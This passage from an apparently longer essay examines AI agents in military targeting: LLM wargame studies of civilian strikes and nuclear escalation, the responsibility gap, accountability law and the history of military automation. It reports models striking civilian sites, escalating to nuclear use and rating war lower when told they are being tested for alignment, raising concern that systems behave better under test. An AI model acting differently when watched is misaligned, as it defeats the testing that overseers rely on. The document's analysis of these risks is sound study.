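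She regards a ban as unrealistic. She advises testing agents much harder, limiting how far a person's judgement may be from the outcome, and no longer treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it can't serve that purpose. Otherwise, she says, a human signature is only for show. If she is right, people will exercise less judgement as these agents spread. Whether they need to exercise it depends on how well the agents judge.

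### Calmer than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the classic source for the view that machines could come to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He argues that a robot has no life to protect, so it can wait for certainty even under fire. It would not act out of revenge for a dead friend, and it could record and report what it sees. *Warfare* (2026) repeats some of these points and cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. If Arkin is right, an armed force could keep unlawful strikes below their old level while humans made fewer decisions, which would count directly against the claim that more judgement is needed.

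One reply is that feelings also hold soldiers back. The feelings that make a rifleman hesitate to shoot a bathing enemy are probably related to those that make him panic on another day, and it is hard to remove only the ones that lead to crimes. Another reply is that a software fault is present in every copy, whereas a frightened soldier's mistake is limited to that soldier. A third is that machines should be compared with a trained crew that has a lawyer on call, since few armed forces would use a frightened young soldier as their standard.

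*Warfare* also raises a legal difficulty. A machine has no guilty mind, so criminal law cannot deter it, and the people who use it may become careless if nobody faces punishment. Arkin's supporters can reply that deterrence exists because people are tempted to break rules, and a machine that reliably followed the rules would not need deterring. That reply is reasonable if the machine does follow them reliably, which researchers can test.

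### No time for a person

Proponents of the argument from speed hold that even good human judgement comes too late. A ship's crew cannot approve each interception when missiles are seconds away. They conclude that officers should leave such decisions to machines, because a force that waits for its officers will lose to an enemy whose machines act in seconds. Davidovic takes the value of speed for granted and calls data processing the bottleneck. Speed is also a reason given for autonomy in military doctrine.

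The argument is strong for missile defence, but a missile over open sea is an unusually clear target, and people can decide in advance which area to defend and what sort of object to shoot at. The strike on the warehouse can wait until tomorrow. Much of what a headquarters does falls between these two cases, and there the argument shows only that delay does some harm. Acting faster than the enemy helps if the decisions are good, so an officer has to weigh the harm from delay against the harm from a mistake.

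Language models also run fairly slowly on equipment that soldiers could carry. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on a gaming laptop with a limit of five seconds per tactical decision. At full precision the models averaged 27 to 31 seconds. Compressing them brought this down to between 17 and 20 seconds, and they still met the limit in fewer than 15% of cases. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, compression also cut the score for tactical quality by about two-fifths and the rate of compliance with the law of war by three-quarters, from 31% to 7.5%. Better hardware will shorten the times, but the uneven damage matters more, because a team that compresses a model for speed and checks only its tactics could miss the larger loss in legal compliance.

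### Language models choosing targets

Researchers have been putting language models in charge of simulated wars for several years. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tried escalated. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted their set-up to test which targets models would strike. In each simulation, a single model ran all six fictional nations in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. A nation could take three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Half were strikes: five on military targets, five on sites with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites, including a refugee camp and a hospital. Drinkall ran each of three models 30 times, with the war set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

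| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one in six | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one in three | 16.83 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two in three | 17.43 |

Six nations with three actions each over 14 turns can make 252 choices. Picking at random from the menu would produce 42 strikes on civilian sites. All three models chose fewer than that, but a lawful commander would have ordered none. The difference between Gemini and LLaMA in civilian strikes is statistically reliable, but GPT-4o's figure could plausibly match either. The models did not differ reliably on dual-use sites, where a strike may be legal.

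Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected death toll, based on three real attacks of the same kind. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average expected toll rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This suggests that a short test may not show how a model would behave in a long campaign, though the menu may have encouraged violence because half the options were strikes. The study had no human players for comparison, and all three models are now old.

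Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. People far from any headquarters would then decide part of the commander's trade-off, as happens when an engineer sets a default score.

Li and colleagues tested nine models on law as well as speed. They wrote 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and built in dilemmas such as human shields and military sites beside protected buildings. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, and three language models marked the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and the small Llama model 31%. The marking models were all among the nine tested and included the two top scorers, which is not ideal, although the checklists left less room for favouritism.

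Most violations seem to have come from failing to identify a legal constraint that applied. Models that identified more of the constraints also broke fewer of them. Recognising whether a rule fits a case is part of judgement, so this is evidence about the models' judgement as well as their legal knowledge. The models also planned worse in cities, where the hard cases are, than in open desert. An 8% failure rate would mean 80 breaches in every 1,000 dilemmas of this kind. Ordinary target lists contain fewer dilemmas, and nobody knows how a tired staff officer would have done on the same test.

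How often a model refused to answer was a poor guide to its legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios, more than twice as many as Claude, but complied with the law less often in those it answered. The three large commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet states, where the fighting was just as violent.

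### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival superpowers in a nuclear wargame. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

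In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Over more than 300 turns, no model picked any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a random accident turned into an all-out attack. Payne had built in these accidents to imitate the confusion of war.

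GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games, mostly through restraint, but won six of the eight with a time limit. Its typical peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. This is a problem for the argument that machines should make decisions when time is short. However, the deadlines were measured in turns rather than seconds. They also came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

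Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That would reverse Arkin's argument. But the rules of the game could also explain why the models escalated. Territory moved towards whichever side escalated more, and a big enough lead won the game. A player that kept making concessions would therefore have lost, and skilled human players might have learned to threaten and bomb as well.

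A different format gave almost the opposite result. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions on 151 scenarios by international relations experts, with no opponent to beat and no score. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

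A third test shows how much the set-up can influence a model's decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, presented the decision whether to launch as a move in a board game where only one side had nuclear weapons and retaliation was impossible. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition.

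GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, and launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's study. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a long game gives the model many chances to use a weapon and a question gives it only one. People also behave differently in a board game than in a policy seminar. Still, each figure mostly reflects the instructions the model was given, so none is a good measure of its attitude to nuclear war.

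### The same question, a different answer

Answers that change when nothing relevant has changed are harder to excuse. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a new order each time. The models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer could ask the system several times and take the majority answer. That would make the advice more consistent, but it wouldn't show that the majority answer was right.

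Language also affected how often some models launched. When the two sides in Touchent's game were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In a version where Sonnet's side was already winning, Touchent kept the instructions in English and told the model which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Opus and Haiku, two other Claude models, also launched less often in Japanese, but the models that almost always launched in English did so in Japanese too.

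*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 models rated how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100. They rated 32 situations, 20 times each, that varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, the only change was a sentence at the start of the instructions telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models.

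The extra sentence, which mentioned an exam, also changed what influenced the models most. Without it, the chance of success was the biggest influence on 17 models. With it, civilian deaths were the biggest influence on 12. Chupilkin finds little sign that the models gave more weight to civilian deaths overall. They mainly gave less weight to success and public support. In the warehouse example, this would mean a lower *V*, the worth of a successful strike.

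These results weaken the case for language models as the calm, consistent judges that Arkin's argument requires. They have little bearing on software that checks each action against fixed rules, which would give the same answer every time but could not have found the hostage. At least for now, agents flexible enough to interpret a new order also vary their decisions with wording, language and chance. Supporters of machine judgement therefore can't assume that a system with the abilities Davidovic lists will also have the reliability Arkin describes.

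### What a simulated war leaves out

None of these tests used a system that an armed force has deployed. A military version may have extra training, classified documents, rules of engagement in its instructions and people who check its work. Scale AI has adapted a Llama model for defence planning, and it could behave better or worse than the public model. Jensen and colleagues say that any system in service needs its own independent tests. Chupilkin's result complicates such testing, because a system that can detect that it is being tested may behave better in the test than in use.

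A menu also rules out much of what commanders use judgement for. A real commander can ask for more information, call an ally, wait a day or think of an option that is not on the list. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the options in a sample of the arms control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time, a fairly sensible position that the original format had given them no way to express. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which also uses models as players, accepts that such experiments cannot replace history, experiments on people or surveys of experts.

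The lack of a human comparison is the most serious gap. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive, but those models are long out of date. The newer studies are good evidence that off-the-shelf models lack stable values on questions of war, but weak evidence that officers would do better. They also don't examine how officers decide what to do with a model's advice, which requires experiments on people.

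### Ability and authority

Even if a future model beat experienced officers and lawyers on every fair test, it would not follow that the model should have the power to approve a strike. A legal adviser may understand proportionality far better than the general but cannot order an attack, because armed forces give that power to people who answer for how they use it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, have affirmed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

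How much a machine's test scores should count depends on why people want a human judge. Davidovic lists four common reasons: safety, knowing who is responsible, human dignity and stable institutions. If the reason is safety, a machine that performs well enough could replace the human, and keeping a slower, less accurate person in charge would lead to more deaths. Good performance would not satisfy someone who believes that only a person may decide to kill another person, and it would only partly satisfy someone who wants to know whom to blame.

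An agent can also end up with power that nobody granted it. The officer who approves the strike on the truck has all the formal authority but has seen only the information the agent selected. Reserving the final decision for a human would not change this.

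## Why automation makes it harder to hold someone accountable

Suppose the agent names the wrong truck as the one carrying the hostage, and a strike on another truck kills the hostage. The officer approved the strike but never saw the search in which the agent made the mistake. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harms like this, for which nobody could fairly be blamed. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to weapons and concluded that armed forces should not use some of them.

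### The argument for a gap

The manual for an ordinary machine more or less determines who is responsible for what happens. The maker states what the machine will do, and anyone who uses it as intended takes responsibility for the results. If a candle sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. A machine that learns while in use stops behaving as its manual describes. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that keeps adjusting to the traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. The lift was not defective either, because it learns by trial and error, which requires making errors.

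Sparrow's example is an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Put together, the two papers make this argument:

1. A war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians.
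2. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control and foresee.
3. Some autonomous weapons will choose targets in ways that neither their programmers nor their commanders can control or foresee.
4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible.
5. So nobody can fairly answer for some of the deaths these weapons cause, and using them is wrong.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must instead change its moral practice and its laws. Sparrow accepts that wars will always include accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that make such accidents typical. He thinks landmines have the same fault.

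Sparrow argued that keeping a human in the loop would only postpone the problem, because radio links fail and the side with faster machines would win. He also saw that the argument applies beyond autonomous weapons. If a pilot fires at an icon that software has wrongly labelled as hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. Decision-support systems raise the same question about an officer in a headquarters.

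### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why.

Simpson and Müller (2016) reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that we already accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame. Engineers build a bridge to carry a stated load and survive a stated size of earthquake. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a once-in-300-years flood, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

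Simpson and Müller call the required reliability a "tolerance level" and want weapons to have one. Governments would set it, engineers would build to it and commanders would keep to the approved conditions of use. Suppose the standard allowed a weapon to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. If everyone had done their job, nobody would be to blame when the weapon attacked ten civilians along with 1,000 combatants. Simpson and Müller also require that the weapon put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. They compare the civilians to villagers below a new dam, who face a new danger that the dam will collapse but are less likely to drown overall.

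This argument is persuasive about blame, but the relatives still want an answer. A defence ministry could tell them who approved the weapon, what error rate it accepted and how it knew that soldiers would have killed more people. The ministry would then be accountable without anyone being guilty, which seems enough to satisfy a weaker version of the first premise. But it can answer only if somebody has measured both the weapon's error rate and the human one, and the human rate is often missing, as it was from most of the recent tests of language models.

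### Answering for a known risk

An artillery officer cannot control exactly where each shell lands but is still responsible for the decision to fire. Sparrow accepts that the same is true of weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its targets is more like a child soldier, who is not fully under the commander's control and can make decisions but is too young to be responsible for them.

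Simpson and Müller argue that his comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and its leader, Joseph Kony, is plainly responsible for their killings. Similarly, someone who gives a learner driver the keys and walks off is negligent, even if the learner can almost drive. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) agrees that leaders are morally responsible if they used a weapon that they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable. Designers and makers who knew about the risk share the responsibility.

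Matthias had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a statistic such as "97% of lifts work almost perfectly" does not rule out errors, and so does not establish who is responsible for one. That is true of a single journey, but whoever installs the lifts is choosing a failure rate for all the journeys. Likewise, an officer who orders 200 attacks with a weapon that is wrong 3% of the time should expect about six mistakes. The officer cannot know in advance which attacks will go wrong, but can fairly be held responsible for accepting that number of mistakes.

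The reply works only if the officer knows the error rate. If a software update raised it to 10% overnight and nobody told the officer, the 200 attacks would produce about 20 mistakes, and whoever released the update without a warning would be responsible for the extra 14. If the weapon had changed its own settings during the mission, there might be nobody to hold responsible for those 14 mistakes. That is a real responsibility gap, though a much smaller one than Sparrow describes. Seumas Miller suggests stopping weapons from learning during a mission, limiting their range and firepower, and using them far from civilians, which would shrink the gap further.

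The fourth premise is the hardest to dispute. Sparrow argues that only something that can be punished can be responsible, and that only something that can suffer can be punished. An armed force could dismantle a drone, but this would not punish it. A machine that could suffer would be a poor substitute for a soldier, because its destruction would matter morally and it was built to avoid such losses.

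### Naming the person in advance

Miller thinks armed forces can close responsibility gaps by redesigning people's jobs. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies close-up video, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. They share the aim of killing the man only if he is burying a bomb, so each of them is morally responsible for the result, jointly with the others. The institution can decide separately, and beforehand, which of them it will hold to account.

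According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Australian defence policy requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI, and officers must document every delegation and transfer of accountability. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) favours placing accountability with the military unit as a whole, through controls and norms for the team, instead of relying on one person's ability to override a machine. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do.

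If someone volunteers in advance to take responsibility for whatever automated weapons do, somebody will answer for the outcome, and a volunteer has less reason than a conscript to complain of unfairness. But volunteering gives that person no control over the weapons. The Australian approach is more useful if the named officer's responsibility is more than nominal, with the staff and records to find out what happened and the ability to stop the system when it goes wrong.

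Such designs may have limits. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents a proof that accountability is impossible in groups of people and AI agents under certain formal conditions. The proof applies only to organisations that meet those conditions, so it may be most useful for identifying arrangements to avoid.

### Too many people, or the wrong one

Dividing a decision among many people can weaken everyone's responsibility. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), citing Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work, warns that responsibility for what AI agents do could become "so diffuse as to lose its bite".

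In the warehouse case, a contractor might have trained the recognition software on buildings from another region. An engineer picked the default score, an analyst decided that an old photograph was good enough, a lawyer reviewed the resulting folder, and the commander relied on all four. Each was at most a little careless, and each can blame someone else. Under Miller's theory, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander are each responsible for the whole result because they acted together. But his account of joint action requires a shared aim, and the contractor may have finished the work years earlier, for several customers, and never have heard of this war. Automation brings more people like the contractor into each decision.

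Blame can also fall on one person who doesn't deserve most of it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, but the operator, as the nearest human, protects the system by taking the blame.

Her first case is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a valve stuck open and water drained from the core. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page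 headline. Yet managers had known about problems with the pipe for weeks and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that they took most of the blame while people with as much influence over the outcome took little. She chose her accidents to illustrate this pattern, so they cannot show how common it is, and *The Accountability Horizon* cites research by Noh in which ordinary people spread responsibility across humans and machines. The punishments armed forces have given after mistaken attacks are better evidence of who gets blamed in war.

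In a single case, responsibility can be spread among contractors and distant offices while the officer who clicked "approve" takes the blame. Adding a human to the loop may then protect the organisation more than it protects civilians. But commanders can also use machines as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement, which Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the most pressing ethical risk. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an officer had no real choice or had one and didn't bother to make it.

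### What the law can reach

For most war crimes, prosecutors have to prove a guilty state of mind as well as an act. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, usually requires intent and knowledge. Attacking civilians, for example, is a crime if the attacker means to attack civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, so it might have convicted an officer who fired without caring what was in a building, but it would not have convicted a commander who honestly and carefully concluded that a food store held ammunition.

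Software makes honest mistakes easier to commit and easier to defend. If a system has been right 97 times in 100, relying on it looks reasonable. In the example of the 1,000 buildings, the stricter officer knew before the first strike to expect about 18 mistakes among the 600 approved. That is not the same as knowing that a particular building is a food store, let alone intending to hit one. The staff of a headquarters can therefore foresee that they will kill civilians by mistake without any of them having committed a crime.

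Command responsibility does not close this gap, because it requires a crime by a subordinate and a weapon cannot form criminal intent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that hours or days may pass between the authorisation and the attack, which lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do. According to the paper, prosecutors could try to use the Rome Statute's "should have known" standard here, but could not rely on the leading case, *Blaškić*.

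Matthew Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021) offers the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control of weapons. It could work well as a model because it would require commanders to learn how a weapon behaves, prevent foreseeable harm and investigate when something goes wrong. But a criminal charge under the doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and there would still be none.

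A state is easier to hold responsible than an individual. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, whatever a state's armed forces do counts as an act of the state, so it makes no difference whether a soldier or a machine carried out the attack. But a state owes reparation under these rules only if the act was unlawful, and an attack based on a reasonable mistake may be lawful. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a law of "war torts", which would make the state liable for the harm that autonomous weapons cause. This would help victims, but the payments would probably not affect an official who left posts vacant in the office that tracks civilian sites.

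Armed forces can also discipline people for negligence or remove them from their posts without proving a war crime. These lesser penalties may be the only ones that fit an honest mistake. That leaves the question of when it is fair to penalise an officer for giving approval.

### A thousand approvals in a day

An officer's approval of a strike can make them accountable for it if they had authority over the strike, enough information about it, time to think and a real ability to refuse. These conditions follow from Matthias's test, in which a responsible person must know the relevant facts and choose freely among alternatives. They mostly describe the officer's circumstances, while a list drawn up by a group of West Point cadets covers what commanders themselves need in order to use autonomous weapons responsibly. According to DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons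 Systems* (2026), the list has four items: understanding, appreciation, choice and reasoning. A commander with all four could still be unable to use them if there were only ten seconds to decide.

An officer who had to approve or reject 1,000 strikes in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each one, even without stopping to sleep, eat or take a call.

Authority is the easiest condition to meet because a written order can grant it, but it can lapse without anyone noticing. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes an AI system that creates further agents, one of which exceeds its authority. If such an agent switches the target to a different vehicle after the officer approves a strike, the officer has not approved the strike that takes place.

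Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read about 360 words, or roughly a page, in 86 seconds. The page might give the type of building, a score and an estimate of civilian deaths. The officer would also need to know how old the evidence is, what contradicts it and how often the software is wrong about buildings of this type. Matthias thought supervision was impossible when a machine has more information than its supervisor, and an officer who relies on a summary written by the system they are supervising is close to that situation.

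The officer does not have to spend the average of 86 seconds on every strike. If 900 strikes were routine and took 30 seconds each, the officer would have almost ten minutes for each of the other 100. But the strikes have to be sorted first, and if software does this and 2% of those it marks as routine are actually hard cases, those 18 will get only 30 seconds each. Carefully considering all 1,000 strikes for half an hour each would take 500 hours, which would require about 63 officers each working an eight-hour shift.

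An officer needs more than a "reject" button to be truly able to refuse a strike. Suppose approving takes one click but each rejection needs a written explanation that takes ten minutes. Rejecting 50 strikes would take more than eight hours and cut the average time for all 1,000 to 56 seconds. The officer may also expect a reprimand for slowing the campaign, or know that a rejected target will go to a colleague more willing to approve it. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* looks at Ukraine, where autonomous systems are spreading in combat, and examines what happens when safeguards formally remain but there are more targets than any operator can review.

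The officer in this example has authority but too little information, hardly any time and probably not much freedom to refuse. Blaming this officer for a mistaken strike would clearly make them a moral crumple zone. The person who decided that one officer was enough for 1,000 strikes had more control over the result.

The officer may only be applying a rule that a general approved, rather than making 1,000 decisions. In that case, the general should sign for the rule. Someone who spends a week setting the threshold, sees the test results and accepts 18 expected mistakes can meet all four conditions. The general's signature would show who made the decision more accurately than 1,000 clicks by the officer would, and it would give investigators a better place to start. It would not cover buildings that do not fit the rule.

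### Whether accountability improves decisions

Accountability can encourage officers to take care before a strike, but it may only identify whom to punish afterwards. Seumas Miller distinguishes responsibility for what has already happened from responsibility for seeing that something happens, which an officer has before the strike. Officers who expect an investigator to ask how old a photograph was have a reason to check its date. How accountability affects them depends on what they expect to answer for. Punishing every bad outcome, however careful the officer was, would encourage officers to reject good targets or collect paperwork to protect themselves. It would also not fix a fault in the software that no officer could have found.

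Three Mile Island suggests that explaining an accident can do more good than finding someone to blame. The presidential commission harshly criticized human failures, but it also recommended paying much more attention to how control rooms present information to operators. Blaming only the operators would have left the next crew with the same misleading instruments.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) gives an example from August 2009, when he led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. The platoon had been fighting in the mountains for 20 hours, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers and then his machine-gun team reported movement, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of them by a ricochet that nearly cost him his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision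 and was responsible for it.

Ramos had clear authority and could have refused. Several sources of information supported the same conclusion, which was wrong. Being accountable did not prevent the mistake. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have prevented it, although he opposes letting a machine make the decision. This is one officer's memory of an event 17 years earlier, so it cannot show whether accountability usually makes people more careful. But Ramos could say what he had heard, whom he had trusted and why he gave the order. An officer who had approved 1,000 strikes in a day could accept responsibility just as quickly but might be unable to explain any of them.

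## How earlier military technologies changed human work

Armed forces have been handing work to machines for well over a century. Goldfarb and Lindsay see three waves. Engines and modern weapons took over much of the moving and firing, which is the action part of a decision. Digital sensors and networks then took over much of the watching and reporting, which supplies the data. Machine learning is now taking over prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that each wave strained the parts of the decision that people still handled, so armed forces often needed more people to handle them.

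If they are right, when a machine takes over one part of a decision, the number of people working on the rest of it should go up. At least some of those people should be exercising judgement rather than keeping the machine running. Plenty of evidence shows that the number goes up, but there is much less evidence about what the extra people decide.

### Machines that moved and fired

Efforts to make aiming depend less on a gunner's skill and experience began before engines. Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, an essay on the history of targeting, traces them back to French artillery reformers of the 1760s, who introduced ballistic tables and elevation screws. But weapons stayed inaccurate for a long time, and armed forces compensated by firing muskets in volleys and bombing whole areas, which took enormous numbers of people.

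By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about two-thirds of the bombs and missiles that US and allied aircraft used were guided, but most air force personnel still worked in supporting roles. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a U.S. Air Force statistical summary of the air war, lists 54,955 Air Force personnel. Only 7,040 were aircrew, while 21,829 worked in logistics and maintenance, about three for every aircrew member. Another 1,857 worked in command and control and 1,356 in intelligence.

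These figures fit the idea that machines move work around. They support the claim about judgement less strongly, because a mechanic who changes a jet engine is highly skilled but doesn't decide whether a strike is worth carrying out.

Bombing created new work that required judgement. Baker draws on the historian Michael Sherry to describe the operations analysts of the Second World War, who calculated how many hours of labour Germany lost for each ton of bombs. In one British study, a single sortie against a city covered the cost of the bomber, and everything after that counted as profit. The analysts had to decide how to measure bombing and how to make it more efficient, but in Sherry's view, the people refining the technique stopped asking what the bombing was for.

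### Radar in 1940

British air defence in 1940 is probably the best example supporting Goldfarb and Lindsay's premise, and it is one of the four main cases in *Information Technology and Military Power* (Lindsay, 2020). Radar automated the detection of aircraft approaching over the sea. Without it, fighters would have had to fly constant patrols in the hope of meeting a raid.

People had to interpret radar data before it could be used to direct pilots. Operators read a raid's distance and likely height from a flickering trace. Neighbouring stations often placed the same raid in different positions, so staff in a "filter room" at Fighter Command's headquarters had to decide which reports were of the same aircraft. The stations faced out to sea, so about 30,000 volunteer observers had to follow the raids inland by eye and ear. Plotters moved counters across map tables, and controllers chose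 which squadrons to send and when. Radar took over watching but created thousands of jobs, and the filter room staff and controllers certainly exercised judgement in theirs.

Results also improved. Fighters could stay on the ground until a raid was on its way, and the Royal Air Force kept enough of them flying that Hitler postponed the invasion. Yet the same organisation, with much the same equipment, did badly a few months later when the Germans switched to bombing at night. Controllers could guide a fighter near a bomber, but the pilot usually couldn't see it in the dark.

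### Sensors in the jungle

In the late 1960s, the United States tried to automate watching on a much larger budget. Operation Igloo White, which Baker puts at $1 billion a year, scattered 20,000 acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle route that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. Relay aircraft passed the signals to IBM computers in Thailand. The computers predicted where convoys would be, and strike aircraft flew to those coordinates. In making these predictions, the computers were already doing a little of the interpreting that Goldfarb and Lindsay assign to the third wave.

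The system could register a vibration but could not distinguish a truck from an ox cart. The North Vietnamese played recordings of engines, drove animals past the sensors and hung buckets of urine in trees to set off the chemical detectors. The US Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over the campaign. The CIA reported that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. When reconnaissance flights failed to find the wrecks, airmen jokingly blamed a creature they called the "Great Laotian Truck Eater".

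The CIA challenged Igloo White's figures, so Baker goes a little too far in saying that nobody outside the system had the standing to do so. But doubting the figures did not give the CIA the power to make the air force stop relying on them. Igloo White is good evidence both that automation can increase the need for judgement and that people may not supply it, because an officer who asked early on what counted as a "destroyed truck" could have saved a great deal of money.

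In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld argued that a headquarters that lacks information can either collect and process more of it or reorganise so that its units need less. He thought American commanders in Vietnam relied far too much on collecting more, until their own staffs could not digest the reports. If he was right, some of the work that automation creates is not worth doing, and a headquarters may grow because it is badly organised rather than because judgement has become more important.

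### Aircraft with nobody on board

Remotely piloted aircraft moved the pilot to a ground station but needed many other people. In 2011, the US Air Force said it took about 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 for a mission. The Predator probably needed fewer people per hour in the air, because it can circle over one house all day, while an F-16 mission lasts a few hours. People often overlook this difference when they quote the figures to show that unmanned aircraft need more people than manned ones. The total number of people rose because armed forces wanted much more surveillance.

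Military video collection grew from a low base. In the 2003 Iraq war, US forces and their allies collected 3,200 hours of video in 720 hours, an average of four to five cameras recording at any moment. Later in Iraq and Afghanistan, cameras consistently outnumbered the analysts trained to watch them, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) from CSIS, a research institute in Washington. A commercial satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Keeping up would therefore take about 31,000 analysts. No one has ever employed that many, so software that analyses these images is mostly doing work that people never did.

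This backlog led to the third wave. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that analysts were spending 80% of their time on mundane tasks and that hiring more of them was the last thing he wanted to do. The second wave had created so much work for the people who interpret information that the Pentagon started looking for a machine to do the interpreting as well.

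Many of the people involved in a drone strike had a say in it. The Intercept (2015) described intelligence on a target passing through layers of offices at the Pentagon or CIA on its way to the president. Permission to fire then went through a military chain of command, with remote operators at the controls and various officials watching the video. Involving so many people does not guarantee good judgement. An official who has the same video and file as the operator adds little unless they know something the operator doesn't or are prepared to stop the strike.

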